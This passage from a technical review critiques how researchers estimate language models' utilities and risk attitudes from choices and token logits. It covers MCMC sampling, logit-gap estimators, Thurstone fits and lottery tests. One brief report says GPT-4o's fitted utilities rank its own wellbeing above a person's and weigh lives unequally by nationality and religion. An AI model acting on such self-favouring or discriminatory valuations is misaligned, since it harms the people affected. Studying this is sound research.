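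Chen and Liu also report that errors barely fell with more data when they fixed the noise scale at 1 or 100 instead of estimating it. But fixing it at 1 sets the top scaled utility to 1 instead of 0.1, an error of 0.9 that more data can't remove. The tests support the claim that estimates improve with more data, but they don't show that 1,000 questions are enough to recover a usable curve from a respondent this noisy. A language model with a noise scale of 0.1 would be much easier to measure, because its scaled utilities would run from 0 to 10.

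### Using the model's choices as a sampler

Zhu and colleagues use Markov chain Monte Carlo instead of fitting a utility curve. This family of algorithms explores a set of possibilities by a random walk, visiting each one with a frequency proportional to a target value. In their version, the language model's variable choices determine whether each step of the walk is accepted, a decision a computer normally makes at random.

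Zhu and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B make 3,000 choices between pairs of gambles at temperature 1. All the gambles paid $0, $50 or $100 and differed only in the probabilities. Each pair appeared in random order. After each choice, the researchers kept the chosen gamble, replaced the other with one drawn uniformly from all possible combinations of probabilities, and asked again without showing the model its earlier choices.

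The procedure works if each gamble z has a positive weight π(z) and the model picks a new gamble z′ over the current one with probability

π(z′) / (π(z) + π(z′)).

Suppose there are two gambles, with weights 3 and 1. When the walk is at the better gamble, it has a 25% chance of leaving at each step, and when it is at the worse one, a 75% chance. Moves in the two directions balance only if the walk spends three quarters of its time at the better gamble, so its long-run visit frequencies match the weights.

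This choice rule is the logistic model with π(z) = exp(U(z)/s), so the logarithm of the visit frequency gives utility in units of the noise scale. This frequency-based measure depends on the noise being logistic with a constant scale. It also describes attractive gambles much better than unattractive ones, because if two gambles differ in utility by five noise scales, the walk visits the better one about 150 times as often. With a nearly deterministic model, the walk would soon settle near a guaranteed $100 and reveal little about other options.

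For comparison, Zhu and colleagues asked the model to state the most it would pay to play each gamble if it started with $100. They treat this price as the certainty equivalent. The stated prices gave a coarser map of its preferences than the choices did. Part of that difference may arise because the researchers smoothed the visit frequencies. The two questions also differ, since one asks for a buying price and the other for a choice.

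Zhu and colleagues then related each map to the model's internal activations and derived a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the activations to make the model more or less risk seeking. The correlation between the two maps' vectors was −0.63 in the first layer the researchers compared and 0.64 in the last. Both vectors shifted the model's choices between gambles in the intended direction. The vector from the sampler had a larger effect on the model's ratings of 150 real-world risks, especially when the researchers tried to make the model more cautious. This is evidence that the sampler's map is useful for changing behaviour, but a map could be useful for that even if its utility gaps were wrong.

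## Reading preferences from token probabilities

If a model's weights are public, an analyst can find a choice probability by running the prompt through the model once. The run gives the logits of "A" and "B", and the gap between them determines the odds of the two answers at any temperature. Estimating the gap from sampled answers instead, with a standard error of 0.1, takes about 500 answers at temperature 1 if the gap is 1. If the gap is 7.6, the model picks "A" 99.95% of the time, and the same precision takes about 200,000 answers. Buchanan and Foster use logits to measure models' attitudes to risk, and use sampled answers where the weights are private.

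### Softmax sampling as a random utility model

Suppose a computer adds a random amount to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. If each random amount is T·g, where T is the temperature and g is drawn independently for each token from the standard Gumbel distribution, the computer picks each token with exactly its softmax probability.

The proof needs only the formula for the Gumbel distribution, P(g ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x)). Token i wins if gⱼ < gᵢ + (zᵢ − zⱼ)/T for every other token j. Hold gᵢ fixed and write t = exp(−gᵢ). The probability that token j falls short is then exp(−t·exp((zⱼ − zᵢ)/T)). Over repeated draws of gᵢ, t has the density exp(−t). Multiplying the probabilities for all the other tokens and averaging over t gives

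P(i) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t·K) dt = 1/K, with K = Σⱼ exp((zⱼ − zᵢ)/T).

The sum K includes a term for token i itself, which equals 1 and comes from the density of t. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/K by exp(zᵢ/T) gives the softmax formula.

*FlashSampling* (2026) traces the result to work by Gumbel in 1954 and uses it to draw tokens without computing the softmax. Sampling from a language model is therefore literally a random utility model, with the logit as the fixed part and the temperature as the noise scale. But the proof is only about how software draws a token. It works for any list of numbers, including the logits of a model with random weights and no consistent preferences, so it doesn't show what the logits represent.

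### The assumption that does the economic work

To get from logits to preferences, Buchanan and Foster assume that the logit of option i in prompt x is an affine function of its utility:

zᵢ(x) = κ·Vᵢ(x) + ζ(x).

The term ζ(x) is the same for all tokens in a prompt, so subtracting one token's logit from another's cancels it. The factor κ converts utility into logit units. At temperature 1, κ is the inverse of the noise scale in the additive model, so, like that scale, it must be the same in every prompt for the logit gaps to be comparable.

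Buchanan and Foster note that expected utility theory fixes utility only up to a positive affine transformation, so multiplying it by κ preserves the model's attitude to risk. This is true, but it gives no reason to think that the logits are such a transformation of utility. If logit gaps grew with the cube of utility gaps, the model would still favour the better option in every pair, but an analyst who inferred utility gaps from logit gaps would get their relative sizes wrong.

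### Portfolios, utility function and estimators

Each question offers two portfolios described by an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ. The returns run from 2% to 18% and the standard deviations from 10% to 55%, which makes 170 portfolios. Buchanan and Foster assume that a portfolio's utility is

V = μ − βR, where R = μ² + σ².

R is the average squared return, so V is the expected value of the quadratic utility function u(x) = x − βx². A positive β means risk aversion. In the example, the first portfolio has an average return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the second has 12% and 20%, so their values of R are 125 and 544. V is higher for the second portfolio by 7 − 419β, so a respondent would turn it down only if their β were above about 0.017.

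For the seven open-weight models, the researchers chose 680 pairs in which neither portfolio was better on both counts, and in which differences in return and in R varied widely and separately. They presented each pair in both orders and took half the difference between the two logit gaps, which cancels any constant bonus for the option labelled A. They then fitted

Δz = κ·Δμ − κβ·ΔR

by least squares. The slope on return gives κ, and dividing the slope on R by it, with the sign reversed, gives β.

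For the five closed models, Buchanan and Foster collected 20 answers to each of 400 pairs in each order, or 16,000 answers per model, and fitted the same equation to the choices by maximum likelihood. An analyst could avoid some of this sampling if the provider reported token probabilities, since the logarithm of P("A")/P("B") is the logit gap divided by the temperature. They report that only Google's service gave them these probabilities, which they used for the diagnostics.

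### Risk aversion and six diagnostics

The diagnostics test whether a model's choices behave as a stable utility function would require:

- Completeness is the share of probability that falls on the labels on offer.
- Reflexivity compares the probabilities of "A" and "B" when both label the same portfolio. Equal probabilities score 1.
- Monotonicity is the share of pairs in which a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk gets the higher probability.
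- Transitivity is the share of three-portfolio chains in which the third comparison agrees with the first two.
- Continuity checks that preference passes through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually turns into a better one.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives compares the odds of A against B before and after the researchers add a portfolio that is worse than both. Unchanged odds score 1.

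The last of these differs from the independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which concerns mixtures of lotteries. None of the six covers that axiom, so a perfect score on all of them would not show that a model maximises expected utility.

Every model scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. The other results were as follows:

| Model | β | κ | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Irrelevant alternatives |
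|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.003 | 0.632 | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.003 | 0.311 | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.004 | 1.482 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.011 | 0.098 | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.008 | 0.249 | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
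| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.005 | 0.162 | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.004 | 0.393 | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.005 | 0.284 | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.381 | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.488 | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 1.044 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

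The last model may be a later version than its name suggests, because the researchers called it through an identifier ending in "latest".

All twelve models were risk averse, and β varied by a factor of nearly four. Starting from a 5% return, Qwen 3 8B would need about one extra percentage point of expected return to accept a rise in standard deviation from 10% to 20%, and Ministral would need about four. The quadratic function explained 89% to 98% of the variance in the open models' logit gaps.

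These estimates depend heavily on the prompt's wording and layout. Buchanan and Foster repeated the open-weight part of the study with two other prompts, a compact table and a version that replaced "options" and "choose" with "comparing" and "select". For Gemma 4, β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002 with the table and to 0.0058 with the rewording. In the example above, the table would cut the extra return needed to offset the risk for Llama from 3.1 points to 0.05. The most risk-averse open model was Ministral with the original wording, Gemma 2 with the table and Llama 3.1 8B with the rewording. β was positive every time, so the finding of risk aversion in this task seems reliable, but the ranking of the models does not.

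### Position and the added option

Many of the reflexivity scores are close to zero, so a model offered the same portfolio twice often chose by label or position. Qwen 3 14B's score implies an average logit gap of at least 7.6 between two identical portfolios. On the estimation pairs, its average bonus for the first option was only 1.4, so an analyst can't measure the bonus once and subtract it everywhere. Presenting each pair in both orders still corrects for the bonus if it is the same in both. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) describes a related fault, in which one-token predictions collapse onto a single label, and partly corrects it with an offset fitted on a small sample.

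Buchanan and Foster's appendix shows that position bias can decide a model's choice between two different portfolios, although their main text argues that the bias has no economic consequence because it appears only when the portfolios are the same. They counted how often an open-weight model picked the same position whichever order the portfolios were shown in. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk, but it happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those where the two portfolios had equal estimated utility. Most of the questions used to find an indifference point are comparisons like these.

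In all seven open-weight models, adding a third portfolio shifted the odds between the original two. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 corresponds to a shift of 2.7 in their logit gap, which multiplies or divides the odds by 15. Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.920 corresponds to a shift of only 0.16. But the score measures shifts in logits, and Gemma 4's logits respond 38 times as strongly to utility as Llama's. Dividing by κ converts the shifts into percentage points of return, giving 1.8 for Gemma 4 and 4.2 for Llama. By that measure, Llama, which has the best score, is less stable than Gemma 4, which has the worst. The conversion is rough because it assumes that every comparison behind a model's average score shifted equally. For most of the closed models, sampling error in the choice frequencies would pull the score below 1 even if the true odds never moved.

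Buchanan and Foster suggest that sensitivity to position and sensitivity to an added option have a common source because the two scores vary together, but the correlation across the twelve models in the table is only about 0.24. Gemini scores 0.000 on reflexivity and 0.802 on irrelevant alternatives, while Gemma 2 scores 0.797 and 0.327.

The problem also occurs outside portfolios. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) found that every kind of added option moved the odds between the original two in classification tasks. An option similar to the wrong answer took probability from that answer. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that probability moves towards the options listed first as the list grows, so presenting two options in both orders does not show how a model would treat twenty options.

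### What survives of an interval scale

According to Buchanan and Foster, a model's ranking of portfolios is relatively stable but its intensity of preference is not. Whether this rules out an interval scale depends on how the logit gaps between portfolios change from one menu to another. For example, the gap might be 2 between portfolios P and Q and 4 between Q and S. If a different menu halves both gaps, the second is still twice the first, and only the arbitrary unit has changed. If it instead lowers both gaps by 1, they become 1 and 3, and no single interval scale fits both menus. Either change counts as a failure on the index of irrelevant alternatives, and the published averages don't show which one occurred.

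Another check in the study challenges the constant κ more directly. When the researchers replaced their selected pairs with random ones, κ rose for all seven open models, by between 7% and 47%, while β changed by at most 12%. For Qwen 3 14B, a utility difference of 5 corresponds to a logit gap of 3.2 using the κ estimated from selected pairs and 4.4 using the κ from random pairs. One explanation is that logit gaps level off as utility gaps grow, since the selected pairs contained more extreme differences. The quadratic function also explained much less of the variance with random pairs, between 48% and 71%. Some of that drop is expected when the differences are smaller, but many logit gaps could still differ from what the assumed utility function predicts.

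The risk-aversion parameter is steadier because it is a ratio, so any factor that multiplies both slopes cancels. An analyst could estimate it from pairs with a logit gap of zero, ignoring the size of all other gaps. The parameter also yields an interval scale. With β = 0.0045, the function u(x) = x − βx² gives returns of 0%, 10% and 20% the utilities 0, 9.55 and 18.2, so the second ten points add about 9% less than the first. As with Holt and Laury's price list, much of that scale comes from the assumed family of functions. A drawback of the quadratic family is that utility falls as returns rise above 1/(2β), which is 44% for Ministral.

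κ itself shouldn't be read as how much a model cares. Training can change the size of logit gaps without a matching change in what they are supposed to track. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) studied the opening token of answers to maths problems. In the version of Gemma 4 31B trained to follow instructions, the favourite opening had a probability of 0.995, yet forcing the model to start with its twentieth choice barely lowered its accuracy. In the version without that training, the probabilities were more even, but accuracy fell from 70% to 55%. The sharper model had stronger preferences among openings that worked about equally well.

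### Installing a known preference

To test the estimator, Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B so that its logit gaps matched those implied by a chosen β. Extra terms in the training objective penalised position bias, answers outside the menu and sensitivity to a dominated third option. The researchers then estimated β on pairs the model had not seen in training.

| Target β | Estimated β | Standard error | Variance explained | Reflexivity | Irrelevant alternatives |
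|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 | 99.9% | 0.994 | 0.948 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 | 99.4% | 0.987 | 0.800 |

Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals. But their own standard errors give intervals of about 0.000081 to 0.000093 and 0.00453 to 0.00459, and both targets lie outside them. The errors in the estimates hardly matter in practice, since even the larger one changes the value of the riskiest portfolio in the study by only 0.2 percentage points of return.

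The test shows that a developer can train a model to have a chosen attitude to risk in this task, and that the estimator can detect it. It can't show that models without this training satisfy the affine assumption, because the training forced the logit gaps to be proportional to utility gaps. Testing the estimator on a model whose logits followed some other rule would be more informative about the original twelve models.

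An earlier training objective, which focused on matching the logit gaps, produced nearly the same β and explained at least 99.8% of the variance. But the scores for irrelevant alternatives were only 0.355 for the lower target and 0.587 for the higher one. So the fit on pairs can be almost perfect even when the gaps change after a third option is added.

The researchers also trained the low-β model with κ set to 1, 2 and 4. Its scores for irrelevant alternatives were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.50, respectively. They attribute the decline to greater sensitivity to the content of the options. Part of the decline, however, results from how the index is calculated, since a fixed shift in utility becomes a larger shift in logits as κ grows. That effect alone would have lowered the score to about 0.80 at κ = 4, so the rest of the decline reflects a real loss of stability.

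### Answers that follow a chain of reasoning

All these measurements use the first token of an answer given without reasoning. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities often differ from what instruction-tuned models go on to write, especially when a model is likely to refuse. Buchanan and Foster reduce this risk by ending the prompt with "I choose Option", although Llama 3.1 70B still put a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the two labels.

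Even with open weights, a reasoning model has to be sampled repeatedly, because its choice probability is an average over chains and the logits at the end of one chain give the probability for that chain only. In the earlier example with chains about expected value and chains about safety, those logits would give 0.99 or 0.1, never the overall 0.63. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) estimates such averages by stopping a chain partway and sampling many continuations.

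The gap in probability between the options at the end of a chain of thought may also be a poor measure of strength of preference. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave seven open reasoning models one another's chains on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The chain accounted for about 99% of the variance in accuracy, so models that read the same chain mostly reached the same answer. How closely their probabilities matched the spread of human opinion depended mainly on which model read the chain. If this carries over to risky choices, the chain determines which option is most probable, but the size of the gap reflects tendencies of the model that have little to do with the reasoning.

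When Buchanan and Foster let four open models explain themselves before answering, β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.0114 to 0.0065 for Ministral, but rose for Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 8B. κ rose and position bias grew in size for all four models. Llama's bonus for the first option went from 0.17 to 2.6 logits. The larger κ explains only part of this increase, because the bonus also tripled when measured in percentage points of return, from 4.5 to 14.

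Temperature also stops being a simple noise scale when a model writes before it chooses. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, had GPT-4o write an assessment of each option and then choose, and estimated how strongly its choices followed expected utility. For one-token answers with fixed logits, this sensitivity should be one-fifth as high at a temperature of 1.5 as at 0.3. In choices between bets on urns, it fell only by about half, from 107 at 0.3 to 52 at 1.5, and even the top of the 90% interval at 0.3 is less than five times the bottom of the interval at 1.5. The assessments also change with temperature, and any error in the assumed utility function looks like noise that no temperature setting removes. Results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were inconclusive.

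### A mean and a standard deviation are not a lottery

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem concerns options with stated outcomes and probabilities. A portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 20% could be an 80% chance of 0% and a 20% chance of 50%, or an 80% chance of 20% and a 20% chance of losing 30%. A respondent with quadratic utility is indifferent between them because they have the same average squared return, but someone who especially dislikes large losses would prefer the first. The prompt does not specify which is meant, so β may partly reflect what a model assumes about the missing details.

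The study also cannot distinguish dislike of risk from a learned association between high standard deviations and bad investments. The menus contain no probabilities to vary, so they cannot be used to check for probability weighting or test the independence axiom.

Reading logits does not require portfolios, though. With open weights, an analyst could run a standard gamble and read the logit gap at each of its 101 probabilities, with the options in both orders, for a total of 202 runs of the model. If the position-corrected gap crosses zero once, the probability at the crossing gives the sure outcome's utility, under the usual assumptions of the standard gamble. κ would not need to be constant, because a gap of zero stays zero when multiplied by any factor.

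## Utilities fitted to pairwise choices and checked against lotteries

Portfolios can be compared by return and risk, but researchers also want to compare outcomes that have no numbers in common, such as getting a kayak and a fall in global poverty. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied 23 language models and fitted utilities to 500 such outcomes, based on how often each model chose one over another. They then added lotteries to the options to see whether the resulting scale also fits choices under risk. The study appeared in February 2025, and a revised version followed at NeurIPS later that year.

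### From forced choices to a scale

In each question, the model sees two outcomes, presented as observations about the state of the world, and must answer "A" or "B" to indicate which implied state it would prefer. The outcomes include "You receive a kayak", "You become a fry cook at McDonald's" and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. The researchers asked about each pair ten times in each order, normally at temperature 1, and pooled the 20 answers. If a model picks the kayak nine times in one order and seven in the other, the kayak's pooled frequency is 80%.

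The researchers then fitted a Thurstone model in which every outcome has its own normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))).

The mean is the outcome's utility. Each outcome has its own variance because some may produce less consistent answers than others. If an outcome has a large variance, its choice frequencies stay closer to 50% whatever the alternative is.

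With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs. By default, the researchers ask about 2N log₂N of them, where N is the number of outcomes. That is roughly 9,000 pairs, or 7% of the total. They start with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often and fit utilities to the answers. They then repeatedly add pairs whose fitted utilities are close and whose outcomes have appeared in few questions so far, refitting each time.

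Choices between outcomes with similar utilities provide the most information about the size of the utility gap. If a model chooses the same outcome 20 times out of 20, its true choice probability could be anything above 86% with 95% confidence, so the utility gap could be anything above 1.1 standard deviations of the noise. Estimating a large gap therefore requires adding up many small ones, along with their errors.

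Critics who reran the published code found that the fitted utility of receiving $600,000 was sometimes higher than that of receiving $800,000. The researchers attribute this to the limited number of comparisons and say that the amounts usually fall into order when they ask about every pair. This is plausible, and a few swaps between neighbouring outcomes hardly affect a ranking of 500. But the size of the gap between two utilities isn't reliable if the fit can get wrong which one is higher.

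### A fit with three outcomes

Suppose a model chooses $5,000 over a kayak in 14 of 20 answers, the kayak over a coffee mug in 17, and $5,000 over the mug in 19. The full Thurstone model has three means and three variances here. Fixing the zero and unit leaves four numbers to estimate, and three frequencies can't determine them. To keep the example solvable by hand, give every outcome a variance of ½, which makes the denominator 1. Each utility gap is then the number whose cumulative normal probability equals the observed frequency:

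u($5,000) − u(kayak) = Φ⁻¹(0.70) = 0.52

u(kayak) − u(mug) = Φ⁻¹(0.85) = 1.04

Setting u(mug) = 0 gives the kayak a utility of 1.04 and $5,000 a utility of 1.56. The remaining comparison, $5,000 against the mug, is a check on these values. The gap of 1.56 implies that the model will choose $5,000 over the mug 94% of the time, and it did so 95% of the time. If the observed rate had been only 60%, no three utilities with equal variances would have fitted well. With 500 outcomes, a computer adjusts all the means and variances together to match the predicted frequencies as closely as possible to the observed ones.

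On a scale where the mug is 0 and $5,000 is 1, the kayak is at 0.66. The calculation used no gambles, so there is no reason yet to treat the kayak as equivalent to a 66% chance of $5,000.

### What accuracy and cycles can show

To test the fit, the researchers set aside some pairs and checked how often the outcome with the higher fitted utility was also the one that the model chose more often. This accuracy rose with a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. In the revised version, Mazeika and colleagues compare GPT-4o with a simulated respondent that answers at random:

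| Measure | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 92.0% | 50.3% |

Average confidence is the share of answers that went to the more popular outcome in each pair, averaged over all pairs. Random answers score above 50% because 20 of them seldom split evenly between the two outcomes.

The researchers also looked for preference cycles, which violate transitivity. They report that the probability of a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models, whereas three independent coin flips would produce one 25% of the time. GPT-4o's probability seems to be above 1%. The paper's revised version gives its logarithm as −1.61, which is 2.5% if the logarithm is base 10 and about 20% if it is natural.

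These results show that the larger models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, did not choose at random when they answered without reasoning. But accuracy and cycles depend only on how the outcomes are ranked. If an analyst replaced every fitted utility with its cube, GPT-4o's accuracy would still be 92.0%. Many pairs are also easy, since almost any respondent that can tell good outcomes from bad ones will prefer a coffee mug to an asteroid impact.

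Mazeika and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by translating the questions into six other languages, changing the punctuation and option labels, and placing the questions after long software-engineering tasks. The fitted utilities remained highly correlated, and their correlation across temperature settings was above 0.99. However, correlation does not depend on the unit of utility, so it would not show whether a lower temperature had widened all the gaps between utilities by the same factor. It can also stay high over a long list of outcomes while individual gaps change a lot, as happened in Trhlik and colleagues' comparison of different tasks.

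### Lotteries as further options

The lottery test does concern the size of the gaps between utilities. The researchers added lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $0, and fitted a utility to each from the model's choices, as they had for the other outcomes. They then compared each lottery's fitted utility with the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.

Suppose a lottery in the three-outcome example gives a 50% chance of $5,000 and otherwise the mug. The average of the utilities of $5,000 and the mug is 0.78. Suppose also that, in 20 answers to each comparison, the model chooses the lottery over the mug 15 times, the kayak over the lottery 13 times, and $5,000 over the lottery 16 times. Taken separately, these frequencies imply utilities of 0.67, 0.65 and 0.72 for the lottery. Its fitted utility is therefore about 0.68, and the error is the difference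 from 0.78, or 0.10.

If the error were zero for every lottery, the fitted utilities would rank lotteries by expected utility. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, they would then be the AI model's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and the frequency-based scale would also be a lottery-based one. The test can also reveal a mismatch between the two scales. The AI model described earlier chose A over B and B over C 76% of the time each, but was indifferent between B and a lottery with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C. With equal variances, the Thurstone model puts B halfway between C and A, and it puts the lottery there too because the AI model is indifferent between the lottery and B. But the lottery's expected utility is four fifths of the way from C to A.

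The model in this example could satisfy every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom and still fail the test, because the utility fitted to B from the choice frequencies was wrong. A large error therefore doesn't show that a model violates expected utility theory. Mazeika and colleagues describe utility as unique up to monotonic transformations, which is true of an ordinal scale, but the lottery test requires an interval scale.

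The mean absolute error fell as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.87. On the researchers' plot, the errors range from about 1.0 for the weakest models to about 0.3 for the strongest. The fitted utilities run from about −3 to 3, so an error of 0.3 is only about a twentieth of that range.

That sounds small, but consider how two very poor respondents would score. Assume that the utilities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, which would produce roughly the reported range. Assume also that each lottery combines two randomly chosen outcomes, with all probabilities equally likely. A respondent that answered at random would have a mean error of about 1.0. A respondent that ignored the stated probabilities and valued every lottery halfway between its two outcomes would have a mean error of

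0.25 × 1.13 = 0.28,

where 0.25 is the average distance of the probability from one half and 1.13 is the average distance between the two utilities.

An error of 0.3 is therefore no better than expected from a respondent that ignores the probabilities. The comparison is rough, because it depends on which lotteries the researchers used. If most of them were 50–50 gambles, the test would be even easier, since a respondent that always took the midpoint would make no error on those. The results support the claim that larger models value lotteries less haphazardly than smaller ones, but they don't establish that any model weights outcomes by their probabilities.

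The error can also be small simply because a lottery's outcomes are close in utility. On a scale that includes an asteroid impact, $0 and $100 might have utilities of −0.5 and −0.3. Any value between them is within 0.1 of their average, so an extremely risk-averse model and an extremely risk-seeking one would both appear to pass. Averaging absolute errors also hides their direction. A model that undervalued every lottery by 0.3 would have the same score as one whose errors averaged 0.3 in size but were random in direction.

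Larger models may do better partly because their answers are less noisy. If a small model's answers are close to 50–50, its fitted utilities are mostly estimation error, and the lottery error will be large whatever its underlying preferences. A more informative test would use two outcomes with very different utilities, vary the chance of the better one from 5% to 95%, and check whether the lottery's fitted utility rises linearly with that chance.

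The researchers ran a second version with events whose probabilities the model had to judge itself. For example, they compared the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election with an average over individual candidates. The error again fell as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.68. They conclude that the models take the likelihood of events into account. But if the candidates have similar utilities, almost any set of probabilities will give a similar average.

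### Exchange rates between lives

The fitted utilities also yield exchange rates between goods. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's utilities equate roughly 10 lives in the United States with 1 life in Japan, and roughly 10 Christian lives with the life of 1 atheist. They also report that GPT-4o's own wellbeing has a higher utility than that of a middle-class American.

In principle, estimating an exchange rate requires weaker assumptions than estimating an interval scale. If a model splits its answers evenly between saving ten Americans and saving one Japanese person, the two outcomes have equal utility on any scale that fits its choices. The analyst only has to assume that choosing each option half the time means indifference, as Mosteller and Nogee did with their dice games.

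The published rates, however, do not come directly from even splits. The researchers fitted a utility to each quantity N of each good X, drew a logarithmic curve through these utilities,

U(N) = a·ln(N) + b,

and calculated where the curves for different goods reach the same height. If the curves for American and Japanese lives have the same slope a, the exchange rate is

exp((b(Japan) − b(US)) / a).

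The exchange rate depends exponentially on the gap between the utility curves, so small errors in utility can become large errors in the rate. Suppose a = 0.3, so that saving ten times as many people adds 0.69 to utility. A gap of 0.69 between the curves then gives a rate of 10 Americans to 1 Japanese person, while a gap of 0.5 would give a rate of about 5 and a gap of 0.9 a rate of about 20. The researchers removed goods whose curves fitted badly, but their cutoff, a mean squared error of 0.05, allows a typical error of 0.22 in each utility.

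If the slopes differ, the exchange rate depends on the number of lives compared. For example, if the curve for the United States is 0.25·ln(N) and the curve for Japan is 0.35·ln(N) + 0.6, one Japanese life equals 11 American lives, but 100 Japanese lives equal about 7,000, or 70 each. One American life equals 0.18 of a Japanese life, which gives a rate of 5.6 to 1. Saving 0.18 of a person can't be tested with a question, so that figure requires extending the curve beyond the data. The researchers combine comparisons in both directions into a single number, but the underlying rate still varies.

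The shape of the fitted utility curve may not reflect how a model values lives. A model might choose 20 lives over 10 as reliably as it chooses 200 over 100, because the numbers differ by the same factor. Its choice frequencies would then fit a logarithmic curve even if it valued every life equally. Lotteries could check this. On a logarithmic curve, the utility of saving 10 people is halfway between that of saving 1 and that of saving 100. If the curve also describes choices under risk, the model should be indifferent between saving 10 people for certain and an even chance of saving 1 or 100, although the lottery saves 50.5 people on average.

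The same study used a more direct method to measure how models value delayed money. The researchers offered models a choice between $1,000 now and amounts from $500 to $30,000 paid after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they fitted a logistic curve to the choices and found the amount at which the model was indifferent. An analyst could do the same with lives by offering a choice between one Japanese life and varying numbers of American lives, then finding the number at which the answers split evenly. That would give an exchange rate without relying on the heights of two separate utility curves.

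### Forced choice and order effects

Critics of the study object that forced choices can make respondents appear to have preferences they don't have. A person asked which of two groups of people should be saved might reject the question and pick a letter only because an answer is required. The researchers reply that economists routinely use forced choices, and that an indifferent respondent will choose each option about 50% of the time once its answers are pooled, whether it answers at random or always picks the same letter.

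This reply works for indifference, but it leaves out respondents that have no ranking of the options. Suppose a model splits its answers evenly between a car and $3,000. If it is exactly indifferent, raising the money to $3,100 should make it favour the money, but if it can't compare the two, the extra $100 may make no difference. The original 50% split is the same in both cases, so the analyst has to ask about the $3,100 offer too.

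Order effects are a related problem, and some critics suspect they dominate the results. Mazeika and colleagues found that when models had no clear preference between two outcomes, they often chose by position. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". The researchers interpret this as a learned way of expressing indifference. In their example, GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders when choosing between a car and $3,000, but consistently takes the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. They also show that averaging over both orders makes the fitted utilities more accurate on held-out pairs across a wide range of models.

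A constant bonus for one position would explain these findings equally well. Such a bonus decides the answer whenever it is larger than the difference in utility between the options, even if the model slightly prefers one of them. Averaging over both orders would improve accuracy in this case too. The three published comparisons are consistent with the car being worth either $2,000 or $6,000 to GPT-4o.

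Pooling both orders also distorts the logit gaps. Suppose that without any position effect, a model's logit gap would be 0.5 for one pair of outcomes and 3 for another, and that listing an option first adds 2 to its logit.

| Logit gap | Frequency without bonus | Pooled frequency with bonus | Fitted gap without bonus | Fitted gap with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 55% | 0.31 | 0.13 |
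| 3 | 95% | 86% | 1.67 | 1.09 |

The preferred outcome stays above 50%, so pooling preserves the ranking. But the bonus makes the larger fitted gap about eight times the smaller one instead of about five times. The critics are right that the Thurstone model mixes order effects into its utilities, but this is more likely to distort the size of the gaps than the ranking.

Token probabilities could help settle the disagreement. An analyst could raise the money in small steps from $1,000 to $10,000 and, at each step, take half the difference between the logit gaps in the two orders, as Buchanan and Foster did with portfolios. If the result stays near zero for a range of amounts around $3,000, the researchers' interpretation is probably right. If it rises steadily and crosses zero at one amount, the model has a graded preference that the position effect was hiding.

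### From fitted rates to a willingness to trade

Critics also object to the phrase "willing to trade", because the prompt only asks the model which of two observations implies a better state of the world. A model could take this as a question about which news it would rather hear. News that 1,000 people in a country have recovered from a terminal illness also implies that they were ill, which may be more surprising for some countries than for others. A model that read the question this way could prefer one report without placing a higher value on the people in it.

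In the revised version, Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with comparing models. The outcomes are relative to a baseline that the prompt doesn't specify, so a model whose baseline already includes a cure for cancer may assign little utility to the observation that cancer has been cured. They report little distortion in practice.

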